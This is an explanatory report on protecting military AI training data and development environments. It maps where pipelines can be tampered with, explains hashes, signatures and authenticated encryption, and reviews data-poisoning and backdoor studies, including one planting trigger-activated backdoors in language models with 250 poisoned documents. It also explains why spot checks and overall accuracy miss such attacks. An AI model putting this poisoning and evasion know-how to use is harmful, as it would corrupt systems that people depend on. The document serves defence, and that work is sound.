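# Protecting the training data and development environment of military AI

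## How a military AI model is built and where it can be tampered with

Armed forces use AI models to pick out vehicles, aircraft and people in sensor recordings. Engineers build such a model from examples instead of writing its rules by hand. They collect the examples, label each one (such as "truck" for a recording of a truck), and run a program that adjusts the model until its answers mostly match the labels. The steps from the sensor to the finished model are called the training pipeline. Because the model learns its behaviour from the examples, anyone who can change the examples can change the behaviour. *AI Data Security* (2025), a guide from the US National Security Agency, the FBI and several allied agencies, starts from this premise.

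Tampering means any unauthorised change to data, labels, code, settings or model files. Data poisoning is a narrower term for deliberately adding or changing training data to make the trained model misbehave. Most of the defences are familiar. *Measuring Security*, a training card for British defence project teams, lists encryption, secure coding and access controls, which all predate modern AI by decades. It is harder to know where in the pipeline to apply them.

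### From the roadside to the model file

*Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2026) uses a small civilian example, a classifier that identifies six kinds of vehicle by their sound at a Melbourne junction. A military version would listen beside a supply road instead, but its files would be much the same.

At the capture stage, a fixed array of microphones records sound to a stereo audio file. After filtering, Dahme had about 9,600 clips of single vehicles, including about 8,100 of cars and only about 260 of trucks. The unit that installs the sensor could tamper with the recordings at this stage, as could the firm that wrote its onboard software, the technician who services it and anyone else who can physically reach it. Military collections are far larger. Antoniuk (2026), in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*, describes thousands of cameras and infrared sensors that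 supply Avengers AI Labs, the Ukrainian defence ministry's platform for training drone models.

A drone may then stream the recording by radio, a ground sensor may pass it through a relay, or a soldier may carry it back on a memory card. The file received should be identical to the one sent, bit for bit. Radio operators and network administrators handle it on the way. An attacker can also insert a machine between sender and receiver and pass on altered copies, which is called a man-in-the-middle attack. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a survey of attacks on vehicle vision, lists this among the ways to poison training data during collection.

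Files from many sensors are gathered in one store and compiled into a dataset, a fixed collection that engineers can copy and train on again. Most of the Ukrainian material comes from DELTA, the country's battle-management system, and the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* gives a figure of 5 million annotated frames. Data engineers, storage administrators, backup operators and any cloud provider can access the stored files. Recordings may be kept for years, which gives an intruder plenty of time to tamper with them. Deleting files can do as much harm as altering them. Removing half of Dahme's trucks would shrink the dataset by about 1.4 per cent but leave the model half as many examples of trucks to learn from.

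Annotators listen to or look at the recordings and label what they contain. The labels take up far less space than the recordings; in Dahme's case they are in a CSV file, a plain text table. Dahme rates this file as highly exposed to relabelling. Changing "truck" to "car" takes one edit and leaves the recording unchanged. The raw audio gets the opposite rating, low for relabelling and high for planting a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a chosen trigger.

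Armed forces outsource some of this labelling. Edwards (2026), in *Enabled Intelligence, Seekr Expand AI Data Labeling for NGA*, reports that the two companies have partnered to label data for the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and for defence programmes. Enabled Intelligence is also set to use 500,000 hours of drone footage from Ukraine, according to Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*. One person watching 2,000 hours a year would need 250 years to watch it all. Labelling all of it would therefore take a large workforce, software that proposes labels, or both, and each extra annotator or program would be able to change the label file.

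Training code turns recordings and labels into material that a model can learn from. Dahme's code converts each clip into a spectrogram, a picture of the sound with time along one axis, pitch along the other and loudness as brightness. Other files link each spectrogram to its label and assign each clip to training or testing. Data scientists and software engineers write the code, but they also import libraries, and often ready-made models, from people they have never met. One altered line of code could add a small bright square to the corner of every truck's spectrogram without changing the audio files. Someone who edits only the test assignments could keep damaged examples away from the people checking the model.

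A training run takes in spectrograms, labels, code, settings and starting weights. Weights are the numbers inside a model that determine its answers. The model makes a prediction, the program measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly, and the cycle repeats. Dahme's small network went through the data 20 times. The run produces a checkpoint, a file that holds the weights. Operations engineers, machine administrators and automated accounts can start, stop or reconfigure the run.

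The checkpoint becomes the model file that a unit loads onto a drone or a sensor. The file consists of numbers, so nobody can spot a malicious change by reading it, as they might in ordinary code. The US Department of Defense (DoD, 2025) recommends in its AI cybersecurity guide that teams keep models in a secure catalogue, where others can find them to use in different missions or train further for new tasks. This is sensible, but it also means that one tampered model can end up in programmes whose staff never saw the original data.

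Responsibility for this work is spread across several groups. *SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides machine-learning work among eight roles, including data engineers, who run the data pipeline, data scientists, who build models, and software engineers, who write the surrounding code. Each group tends to trust the files it receives from the one before. The attacker Dahme describes can exploit that trust with only write access to any one stage whose output nobody signs.

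### Encryption, hashes, signatures and certificates

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the secret key can read it. It protects recordings on a stolen disk or an intercepted radio link, and NSA recommends AES-256, a standard cipher with a 256-bit key. With some encryption methods, however, an attacker who can't read the scrambled file can still flip bits in it, and the receiver decrypts a damaged recording with no warning. Authenticated encryption adds a check value that lets the receiver detect such changes.

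A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. The common SHA-256 method produces a 256-bit hash for a file of any size, and in practice changing any bit of the file changes the hash. Storing the hash beside the label file is a weakness, because an intruder who can rewrite both can replace the hash with one that matches the altered file.

Digital signatures deal with that problem. The signer uses a secret private key to create a signature from the file's hash. Anyone with the matching public key can then check who approved the file and whether it has changed since. Signing millions of files separately is clumsy, so a team can instead sign a manifest that lists every file and label in the dataset with their hashes. NSA advises signing the original data and having anyone who later revises it sign the revision. Those signatures support the data's provenance, the record of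 where it came from and who changed it, when and how.

A public key does not identify its owner, so the person checking a signature needs another way to know whose key it is. A certificate is a signed statement from a trusted authority that a key belongs to a particular owner, such as sensor 114. If the sensor goes missing, the authority can revoke the certificate, but only once someone notices the loss.

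Authentication establishes who or what is requesting access, using a password, a smart card or a device certificate. Authorisation decides what that person or device may do. An annotator with a valid card might have permission to edit labels in one batch, but not to delete recordings or start a training job. A system can check every login carefully and still have almost no authorisation if it lets all users write everywhere. Least privilege is the rule of giving each person, program and device only the access required for its task.

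### Secret, intact and false

A training example can be false even if the recording behind it stayed secret and kept its integrity, meaning that nobody changed it without authority. Suppose an enemy parks an inflatable tank in a field. A drone films it, signs and encrypts the video on board, and sends it home. Nobody intercepts or alters the video, but an annotator in a hurry labels it "tank". Every signature check passes because the signature covers only what the camera recorded, not what stood in the field.

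The word "integrity" can hide the difference between data that is trustworthy and data that nobody has altered. The US intelligence community's definition, which NSA quotes, covers how far people can trust data because of its provenance, its lineage and its fit with the rules that govern it. For data in motion, the definition is narrower and means that nobody has changed the data unexpectedly and that someone can verify this. Hashes and signatures provide only the narrower kind of integrity. NSA's guide makes a similar point about content credentials, which are cryptographically secured records of a media file's origin and edits. They give useful context but cannot by themselves show whether the content is true.

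### The DoD's three forms of model poisoning

DoD sorts model poisoning by what the attacker changes. In data injection, the attacker adds new data and leaves the original alone. For example, an attacker could try to plant a backdoor in the vehicle classifier by adding fifty truck clips, each labeled "car" and ending with a faint tone. If this worked, the model would learn to classify anything with that tone, the backdoor's trigger, as a car.

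Data manipulation alters existing inputs or labels in the dataset. For example, in Dahme's main experiment, relabelling a few dozen truck clips as cars was enough to make the model miss nearly every truck.

Logic corruption changes the learning process or the model itself. An attacker could edit the training settings so that the model isn't penalised for missing a truck, or alter the weights in the finished checkpoint. Signing the dataset prevents neither attack, so the code, the machines and the model file need their own defences.

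In the DoD's description, either the attacker gets into the training environment or poisoned data comes in through a supplier. The inflatable tank has an effect similar to data injection, but it does not really fit this description, because the army's own drone recorded it and the enemy never touched a computer.

### Four attackers and the access they start with

An outsider has no authorized access and must find a way in, such as a badly configured server, a stolen password, or an unprotected radio link. Encryption and authentication work best against this attacker. But an outsider can sometimes avoid breaking in by planting corrupted data or malicious code in a public dataset or software library and waiting for a developer to download it.

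A compromised supplier or labelling firm already has legitimate access to part of the pipeline, whether it is dishonest or has itself been hacked. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence excludes applicants to Avengers Labs that have owners or managers with ties to Russia, do business there, are under sanctions or operate in occupied territory. These rules screen for loyalty, so they do little about an honest company whose computers have been hacked.

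Insiders have valid credentials and a reason to be there, so authentication does not stop them. They may also know which checks run and when. Organisations can limit insiders by narrowing what they are authorised to do, requiring a second person to approve important changes, and keeping logs that insiders cannot edit. DoD's suggested controls for AI development include separation of duties, dual authorisation and personnel screening.

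The fourth attacker is an enemy who controls what the sensor sees. In *The Data Is the Target*, Bresnick and Probasco (2026) argue that military reliance on AI to analyze large amounts of data makes data corruption a possible strategy. An enemy can use decoys, disguised vehicles or a loudspeaker playing engine noise to create false data without access to the pipeline. Cryptography only protects that data from being altered on its way to the training run, so it doesn't remove the falsehood.

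These categories can overlap. An enemy who at first controls the scene a sensor observes can gain something close to an insider's credentials by capturing the sensor and its private key.

### What is particular to defence

Dahme had only 260 trucks from civilian traffic. An army may have far fewer recordings of an enemy's newest air-defence launcher, which could be the one class it must not miss. When a class has few examples, an attacker needs to change only a few of them, and overall accuracy, the usual measure, hardly changes. If trucks make up 2.7 per cent of the test clips, a model that gets every truck wrong loses at most 2.7 percentage points of accuracy.

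Military sensors also sit where the enemy can reach them. A ground sensor may spend months in a ditch, without the walls and guards that protect a data centre. Janes reported in August 2026 on a British project that will use Ukrainian data to turn fibre-optic cables into AI-enabled sensors. A long cable is hard to guard along its whole length.

Classified networks keep many outsiders away, but data still has to get in, often through a cross-domain solution, a gateway that inspects data and passes it between networks of different classification. If the gateway converts a video into a safer format, the hash changes and the sensor's signature no longer matches. The gateway therefore has to check the sensor's signature before the conversion and add its own afterward, and everyone on the receiving network has to trust the gateway.

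Contractors build many of the models. By June 2026, more than 100 companies were training models on Brave1 Dataroom, another Ukrainian platform, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*. Service members collect the platform's source recordings, and it runs on software from the American company Palantir, according to the ministry's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*. So even a drone model built entirely by Ukrainians can depend on a foreign supplier's code.

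*Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that British firms at Avengers Labs work inside a secure perimeter and cannot download the dataset. Ukraine also anonymises the data and releases it after a delay. These precautions mostly keep information secret, so an army that buys one of the resulting models still has to trust the contractor's code, its training settings and the file it delivers.

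The effects of a bad dataset can last for years because military equipment stays in service for a long time. Dahme expects that signed training records may have to support a family of models for a decade or more, long enough that a future quantum computer could forge the signatures commonly used today. Retraining creates more opportunities for tampering, because each new batch of data goes through the same stages. The main protection differs by stage, and each protection has a gap that another measure has to cover.

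| Stage | Typical tampering | Main protection | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | Altered sensor software, false recordings from a captured device | A signing key for each sensor, inside tamper-resistant hardware | Decoys and staged scenes |
| Transfer | Interception and substitution on the way | Authenticated encryption between known devices | Changes before sending or after arrival |
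| Storage | Edited, added or deleted files | A signed manifest of hashes | Data that was already bad when someone signed it |
| Labelling | "Truck" changed to "car" | Narrow write permissions and a second annotator's check | Annotators who collude or make the same mistake |
| Training code | Malicious edits, compromised libraries | Code review and signed, fixed versions of imported software | Flaws that reviewers overlook |
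| Training run | Changed settings or swapped inputs | Hardened, isolated machines that verify every input before starting | An administrator who controls the machines |
| Model file | Altered weights or a substituted file | A signature that the receiving device checks before loading | A backdoor that the model learned in training |

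## How little tampering is needed to change a model

Dahme relabelled 48 truck clips as cars. The resulting model classified 95.7 per cent of the test trucks as cars, but its overall accuracy was 87.6 per cent, the same as that of a model trained on the correct labels.

The 95.7 per cent is an attack success rate, the share of targeted test cases on which the model gives the answer the attacker wanted. It is an average over three training runs with different random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices. With only three runs, Dahme's 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from 88.4 to 100 per cent. Dahme also tried larger doses. The second column below compares each dose with the roughly 182 trucks in the training set.

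| Labels changed | Share of training trucks | Overall accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 87.6% | about 0% |
| 48 | 26% | 87.6% | 95.7% |
| 96 | 53% | 87.4% | 94.9% |
| 192 | 105% | 86.4% | 95.7% |

Dahme describes the smallest attack, which corrupted 48 labels, as affecting 0.5 per cent of the dataset. It also affected a quarter of all the trucks the model had to learn from, which explains much more about why the attack worked. Doubling the number of corrupted labels had no further effect, so fewer than 48 might have been enough, but Dahme didn't test a smaller number.

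### Why overall accuracy hides the damage

Overall accuracy is a weighted average. Let s be a class's share of the test clips and r the share of that class the model gets right. With six classes:

accuracy = s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + s₃r₃ + s₄r₄ + s₅r₅ + s₆r₆

Suppose an attack affects only trucks and lowers their r to r′. The other five terms stay the same, so accuracy falls by s × (r − r′). Since r can't be above 1 and r′ can't be below 0, the fall can't be larger than s, which is 2.7 percentage points for trucks.

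This derivation does not depend on sound or on the type of model. Dahme applies it to thermal cameras, radar, lidar and radio receivers, without running experiments on any of them. Tampering is even harder to detect from overall accuracy when the military target is rare. If a dataset of 100,000 images contains 200 of a new air-defence launcher, a model that never recognises the launcher loses at most 0.2 percentage points of accuracy. Two training runs on identical data can easily differ by that much.

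Scoring each class separately exposes the attack on the trucks. The usual tool is a confusion matrix, a grid with a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class. Dahme's percentages fit a test set of 39 trucks. If that was the number, the truck row would have shown about 37 of them in the "car" column. A single score can also expose the attack if it gives every class equal weight. With six classes, a fall of 95.7 points in one class lowers that average by about 16 points instead of 2.6.

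Per-class scores are only as reliable as the test set. Someone who can relabel trucks in both the training and the test files can make the model's wrong answers count as right, so the test labels need their own storage and write permissions. The test set also needs enough examples of the rare class. With only five launchers, one misclassified image changes the launcher score by 20 percentage points. Per-class scores also will not reveal a working backdoor, as Dahme acknowledges, because ordinary test clips don't contain the trigger.

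### Figures that do not fit together

Some of Dahme's numbers are hard to reconcile. Cars make up 84.4 per cent of the clips, so a program that always answered "car" would score 84.4 per cent. The clean model scores only 3.2 points higher. If it got every car right, it recognised only about a fifth of the other clips. It may have missed some cars and done better on the other classes, but readers can't check this. Dahme recommends per-class scores but publishes none for the clean model.

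If the clean model recognised nearly all the trucks, failing to recognise 95.7 per cent of them should have lowered accuracy by about 2.6 points, to 85.0 per cent, but Dahme reports no fall for the 48-label attack. The paper argues that a fall of this size is smaller than the normal variation between training runs. That might explain why nobody would notice the fall, but not why it is absent from the results.

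The clean model may already have got some trucks wrong, for instance by calling them buses, and changing a wrong "bus" to a wrong "car" doesn't lower accuracy. The clean model may also have mistaken some cars for trucks, an error the poisoned model avoided because it hardly ever answered "truck". Cars are so common that correcting this error on about 3 per cent of them would make up for all the lost trucks. In that case the attack changed the results for two classes, so the bound, which applies only when one class is affected, doesn't hold. The damage would then be even better hidden than the bound would imply. The figures could also contain a mistake.

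The 192-label run has a more obvious problem, because the training set contained only about 182 trucks to relabel. The figure is exactly 2 per cent of 9,600, so it may be the number of labels the program was set to change rather than the number it changed. If the program relabelled every truck in the training set, the model had no correctly labelled trucks to learn from, and the run provides little evidence about the effect of small amounts of tampering.

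The jump from about zero to 95.7 per cent is also surprisingly abrupt. After the 48 changes, about 134 training trucks still had the right label, so most of the evidence would still point to "truck" for a clip that sounds unmistakably like one. The near-total collapse is easier to understand if this small network could already barely tell trucks from cars, and a modest change in the labels was enough to move the doubtful clips to the far more common class.

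The recordings are public and Dahme has released the code, so the experiment would be easy to repeat. Until someone does, the figure of 48 is best read as a result for one compact network and one small class, not as a general threshold. Dahme lists both the compact network and the small class as limitations.

### Backdoors and the number of poisoned examples

Unlike relabelling, which makes a model wrong about trucks in general, a backdoor should cause errors only when the trigger appears. The best-known early demonstration is BadNets, a 2017 paper by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg. It showed that a small number of training examples carrying a trigger pattern could plant a backdoor, according to the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025).

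Dahme also tried a backdoor, stamping a small bright square on the spectrograms of the relabelled trucks. The model then misclassified 94.87 per cent of trucks as cars whether or not the square was present, so the square added nothing to the effect of the false labels. Dahme concludes that backdoor attacks on rare classes generally have the same effect as relabelling alone, but a test of one visible trigger on one dataset is weak evidence for such a broad claim.

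Experiments on language models provide much better evidence on how the number of poisoned examples needed depends on the size of the dataset. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch. These had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights), and the larger ones were trained on proportionally more text. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into that text. Each document contained ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared.

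Adding 250 poisoned documents to the training data produced a working backdoor in models of every size tested, but 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training text for the largest model, which had 13 billion parameters, and 0.0035 per cent for the smallest model trained on its standard amount. The largest model was no better protected, even though it was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

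Souly and colleagues found a similar result in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. They trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

Producing gibberish is a very simple behaviour, and the researchers chose it partly because they could measure it without extra training. More complicated behaviour might take more documents. They did not test whether a backdoor planted this early survives realistic versions of the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In a separate experiment in which a trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

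The figure of 250 should not be applied to vehicle recognition. A plausible reason the number stays constant as the training data grows is that ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so even ten thousand more clean documents would do little to counteract it. In vehicle recognition, every correctly labelled truck contradicts Dahme's 48 false labels, and ten thousand more would probably repair that model.

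Getting a few hundred poisoned items into a dataset collected from the web is realistic. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues described one route in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023). Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions. Some of the domains on these lists expire, and anyone who buys one can choose which images it sends to people who download the dataset later. The researchers found that a buyer could control a modest fraction of a dataset this way. They also checked whether anyone was already doing this and reported that nobody was.

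### Tests on military vehicles and military sensors

Military developers also use this public material. In *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, write that building military models without public datasets or ready-made models is very slow and sometimes impossible. Their own poisoning test is much closer to a military case than Dahme's, and the attack was much less successful.

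The researchers gathered 1,456 publicly available photographs of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks, and used them to fine-tune two versions of YOLO, a popular model that finds and names each object in a picture. They put a small patch on some of the training images and changed the labels in those images to "military truck".

With 20 per cent of the images poisoned, which they tried only on the newer detector, the attack success rate never exceeded 10 per cent. At 30 per cent it ranged from about 17 to 39 per cent, depending on the detector and the size of the patch. The highest rate was 52.2 per cent, with 40 per cent of the images poisoned. By then the detector's score on clean images, which combines missed and false identifications, had dropped from 94.2 to 71.5 per cent, a decline that any routine test would have caught. Often the detector also mistook clean images for military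 trucks at least as frequently as patched ones, so Liezenga and colleagues suspect that the false labels, not the patch, caused the errors. Dahme's bright square had the same problem.

The dataset was small, most of the pictures were taken from the ground, and software added the patches afterwards, so the result is weak evidence of what would happen when a drone looks down at a tank with a real patch painted on its roof. It also does not show that detectors always need heavy poisoning. In *CIS-BA* (2025), the trigger was a person holding an umbrella overhead, and success against an older YOLO detector levelled off once the poisoned share passed 0.9 per cent, while ordinary detection stayed stable. Yet *BadDet+* (2026) reports that existing attacks on detectors still fail in some cases even when the poisoned share is increased substantially. The choice of trigger and training method seems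 to matter at least as much as the poisoned share.

The attacker did much better with radar images. In *Noise-Aware and Dynamically Adaptive Federated Defense Framework for SAR Image Target Recognition*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) worked with synthetic aperture radar, which produces images from radar echoes in any weather. Their main dataset, MSTAR, covers ten vehicle types, including the T-72 tank and the ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun, with fewer than 300 training images of each. They split the images among ten simulated sites and used federated learning, in which each site trains its own copy of the model and sends only the resulting changes to a central server, which combines them. This method would suit an alliance whose members don't want to share recordings.

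When one site out of ten was malicious and the server simply averaged the sites' contributions, the attack succeeded 85.2 per cent of the time, while accuracy on clean images was 92.8 per cent. Two malicious sites raised the success rate to 95.6 per cent. A defence that the researchers designed for radar images cut the single-site rate to 2.8 per cent. The attackers had full control of their own data and training, but had not tailored their trigger to beat this defence. Without such a defence, one partner's poor security could compromise the model that all the partners use.

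In *Securing Contrastive mmWave-based Human Activity Recognition against Adversarial Label Flipping*, Singha, Bi and colleagues (2024) trained models to recognise six hand gestures from short-range radar, with 1,775 recordings of each gesture. Randomly changing 20 per cent of the training labels, about 1,260 out of 6,300, cut accuracy from between 96 and 98 per cent to around 70 per cent. A drop that large is obvious, but the false labels are harder to spot because, as the paper points out, radar pictures of a push and a pull are not intuitive to a human eye. People who audit labels on military radar data will often have the same difficulty.

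Radio and infrared models are vulnerable in tests too. *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classification* (2026) tested an attack on models that identify how a radio signal encodes its data. In simulation, the attack succeeded around 95 per cent of the time when 5 per cent of the training signals were poisoned. In *Physical Backdoor*, Yin, Lou and colleagues (2024) attacked detectors that use thermal cameras. Their success rate reached up to 98.21 per cent in digital tests, and they also tried their triggers in front of a real camera at a traffic intersection and in a car park. The attack depended heavily on the trigger's temperature, so a check of ordinary colour photographs might not reveal the trigger.

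There is less evidence on overhead imagery. In *Adversarial attacks on object detection systems*, Buhrii (2023) tested several intensities of poisoning on a detector of armoured vehicles in satellite images. In *OOBA*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) developed a backdoor for detectors that work on overhead images, such as those from drones. The vulnerability of satellite-image models is relatively unknown, according to the description of geoLab's *Satellite Data Poisoning Project (SDPP)*, which studies this kind of attack.

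An attacker who does the training may not need to alter the stored dataset. *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning* (Raj and Arora, 2025) considers a customer who gives an outside firm a few hundred labelled images and asks it to adapt a ready-made detector. The firm leaves the detector's original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on that contains the backdoor. The customer's copy of the images would still match its hashes.

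### Laboratory results and attacks in the field

All of these results come from laboratory experiments in which the researchers chose the data, gave the imagined attacker the necessary access and measured the outcome on their own models. None is a confirmed poisoning of a military model in service, and Liezenga and colleagues still treat it as an open question whether poisoning is a realistic threat to military detectors.

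This research found no case of such an attack, but that is weak evidence that none has happened. To confirm one, investigators would need the original training files or the trigger, and would have to show that someone caused the fault on purpose. A model that confuses two vehicles because an attacker planted 48 false labels looks much like one that confuses them because an annotator was careless. An armed force that found a backdoor would also have good reasons to keep it secret, since the enemy would otherwise learn that the trigger no longer works.

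### How strong the protection has to be

The amount of tampering needed in these results ranges from 250 documents among billions of words to 40 per cent of a photograph collection. A defender should plan for the low end, because the attacker can choose the rarest class, the weakest site and the most effective trigger. Small attacks also need the least access. An annotator could make 48 edits in an hour, and they would look like ordinary corrections.

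Spot checks can easily miss tampering on this scale. An inspector who listened to a random 1 per cent of Dahme's clips, and recognised every false label, would have only a 38 per cent chance of hearing at least one of the 48 falsely labelled clips. For a 95 per cent chance, the inspector would need to listen to about 580 clips. Souly and colleagues trained their largest model on text equivalent to about 155 million documents of the same average length as the poisoned ones. Someone who read 10,000 of these documents at random would have a 1.6 per cent chance of finding a poisoned one.

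The protection therefore has to cover every label and every file, and a single unauthorised change has to stop a training run. Hashes can meet that standard because they reveal a change however few files an attacker alters, and Dahme proposes signing the whole dataset for this reason. Permissions need to be equally strict, since someone using an annotator's valid account can make 48 false edits before anyone signs the result. When an outside firm or a partner site does the training, the buyer also needs some control over the machines and code there, because even a perfect record of the data doesn't show what the trainer added.

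Scoring each class separately takes almost no extra work and should be routine, with the rare and dangerous targets listed first. It would probably have caught the attack on the trucks. It can't replace the other measures, because the model has already learned from the false labels by the time it is scored, and a good backdoor doesn't change the scores.

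## Authenticating sensors and encrypting data in transit

A hash reveals tampering only if someone computed it before the tampering. The safest place to hash a recording is inside the sensor, before the file is sent over a radio link or carried on a memory card. Staff at the receiving base also need to know which sensor made the file and whether that sensor was running the right software.

Take a camera beside a supply road, sensor 114 on its network, that sends video to a base some kilometres away.

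### The camera's key and its software

Before installation, a security chip inside the camera generates a private key and the matching public key. The chip signs data on request but has no command for exporting the private key. A certificate authority then must verify that the public key belongs to this camera. NIST, the US standards agency, states in its signature standard FIPS 204 that linking a public key to an identity requires proof that the owner holds the private key. The camera can supply this proof by signing a random number that the authority has just chosen.

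An attacker who gets hold of a sensor, such as a camera left in the field, can measure how long its chip takes to sign or how much power it draws, and can sometimes work out the key from that, even if the chip never exports it. NIST's default way of signing mixes fresh random numbers into every signature, which makes these attacks harder. The standard also permits a version without the fresh randomness, but advises against using it on devices exposed to such attacks unless they have other protection.

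The key identifies the camera but not the software running on it, so an attacker who replaced that software could have a genuine chip sign doctored video. Secure boot guards against this. When the camera switches on, the first program to run comes from memory that nobody can rewrite, which also holds the manufacturer's public key or a hash of it. This fixed starting point is called a hardware root of trust. The first program checks the manufacturer's signature on the next one, which checks the operating system, which checks the camera program. If any signature is wrong, the camera will not start. The camera also stores a minimum version number that can only go up, and it rejects any older software, because an old release with a known flaw still has a valid signature.

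Some security chips record a hash of each program as it loads and unlock the signing key only if the hashes match approved values. If someone started modified software on a camera with such a chip, the camera couldn't sign anything.

Secure boot checks programs as they load, so it doesn't stop an attacker who takes over a running program through a bug. It also fails if the manufacturer signs bad code or if someone steals its signing key.

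### What the camera signs

The camera cuts its video into ten-second segments. For each segment it fills in a short record and signs it:

record n = sensor number, start-up count, segment number n, time, place, hash of the video, hash of record n − 1

The camera has to sign the video's hash together with the time, place and other details, using one signature. If it signed them separately, someone could attach Tuesday's time and place to Monday's video, and both signatures would still be valid. An annotator who identifies a blurred vehicle by knowing which unit used the road that day could then label it wrongly. If a team sets aside everything from one month for testing, a false date could also put test footage into the training data.

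Segment numbers begin again from 1 when the camera restarts, such as after a power cut, so the camera also keeps a start-up count in permanent memory. The combination of the two numbers never repeats.

### What the base checks

The base first checks that a trusted authority issued the camera's certificate and hasn't revoked it. Then it checks the signature on the record, hashes the video and compares the result with the hash in the record. If the signature is invalid or the hashes differ, the file or its record has changed since the camera signed it, through tampering or radio noise.

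A replayed recording passes all these checks because it is genuine. Someone with control of a relay station could save Monday's video of an empty road and send it again on Tuesday while a convoy goes past. They could also send the same fifty clips repeatedly to give them extra weight in training. The signed time helps a little, but a base that accepts memory cards several days late can't reject recordings just because they are old. Instead, it keeps a list of the start-up counts and segment numbers it has already accepted from sensor 114 and rejects any repeat.

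Segments can arrive out of order without any tampering, because a radio network may send them by different routes. The base holds the last few segments, sorts them by number and checks that each record contains the hash of the previous record.

If segment 59 arrives right after segment 57, segment 58 is missing. An attacker can't hide the gap by renumbering segment 59, because that would invalidate its signature. A loss at the end of a recording is harder to notice, because no later segment arrives to reveal the gap. The camera can therefore sign a closing record when it stops, and a short status record every minute while it has nothing to send. If the segments stop and the base receives neither record, something is wrong.

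The base can't tell from a gap in the files what caused it, because a flat battery, a hill and a jammer can all leave the same gap. An enemy who jammed the link whenever a rocket launcher drove past could keep the launcher out of the dataset, even though every file that arrived had a valid signature. If the camera has enough storage, it can keep a copy of each file and resend it later. Otherwise, the base should at least give the list of gaps to the people who compile the dataset, who can check whether the losses coincide with particular vehicles, hours or places.

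### Encryption with and without a tag

A signature doesn't hide the video, so the camera and the base also encrypt the link. They use their certificates to authenticate each other and then agree on a temporary secret key. TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, can do both, and NSA recommends it for moving AI data. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the agency now wants operators to move to TLS 1.3.

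A common choice for the encryption itself is AES-GCM. AES turns the key and a counter into a stream of random-looking bits, S. The camera combines this stream with its data, P, using "exclusive or" (⊕), which gives 0 where two bits match and 1 where they differ. The result is the encrypted data, C:

C = P ⊕ S

The base generates the same stream and recovers the data, because C ⊕ S = P. An attacker doesn't know S. But anyone who flips a chosen pattern of bits, D, in the encrypted data flips the same bits in the decrypted data:

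(C ⊕ D) ⊕ S = P ⊕ D

If a simpler sensor only encrypts its data this way, an attacker can alter the data without decrypting it. For example, the characters "4" and "5" differ by one bit in standard text encoding. If the grid reference always sits at the same point in the packet, an attacker who knows that its kilometre digit is a 4 can flip that bit to make it a 5, which shifts the recorded location by a kilometre. In uncompressed audio, flipping the same bit in every thousandth sample would add a faint, regular crackle, though only an experiment would show whether a model could learn it as a trigger. Compressed video is harder to manipulate this way because most flipped bits garble the picture.

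GCM fixes this problem with an authentication tag, a 128-bit value that the camera computes from the encrypted data and the secret key. The tag also covers anything that has to travel unencrypted, such as a packet number. The base computes the tag again and discards the packet if the two tags differ. The tag takes up 16 bytes of a 1,200-byte packet, a little over 1 per cent.

The method is known to be insecure if two packets encrypted under the same key share a starting value, or nonce. A camera that kept its old key after a restart and began counting from zero again would encrypt two packets with the same stream. An eavesdropper could combine the packets so that the stream cancels out, revealing much about both. The repeat can also reveal the secret used to make the tags, which would let the eavesdropper forge new ones. Agreeing on a new key at every start avoids the problem.

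The camera's signature stays with the video file, so it can reveal an edit that someone makes in storage a month later. The tags only detect changes made in transit, because the base removes them along with the encryption when the video arrives.

### Shared keys, signatures and captured sensors

A GCM tag is a message authentication code, a check value that both sides compute with the same secret key. These codes are short and quick to compute, which suits small, battery-powered sensors. A team could attach one to each recording instead of a signature.

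The damage an enemy can do with a captured sensor depends on how the army distributed the keys. If all the sensors share one key, an enemy who extracts it from one can forge recordings from all of them. Giving each sensor its own key limits the forgeries to the captured sensor. Signatures limit the damage in the same way, so they are no better in this respect than authentication codes with individual keys.

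The bigger difference is that a receiver needs a sensor's secret key to check its authentication codes, but only its public key to check its signatures. A base that checks codes therefore has to hold the secret keys of all its sensors, and an intruder there could forge recordings from any of them. Every labelling firm and training site that wants to check recordings for itself would need the same secret keys, and so could also forge recordings. The public key is useless for forging. This is a strong reason to sign training data, which passes through many organisations and may sit in an archive for ten years. A sensible design uses both, with a code on every packet to protect the link and a signature on every segment to protect the archive.

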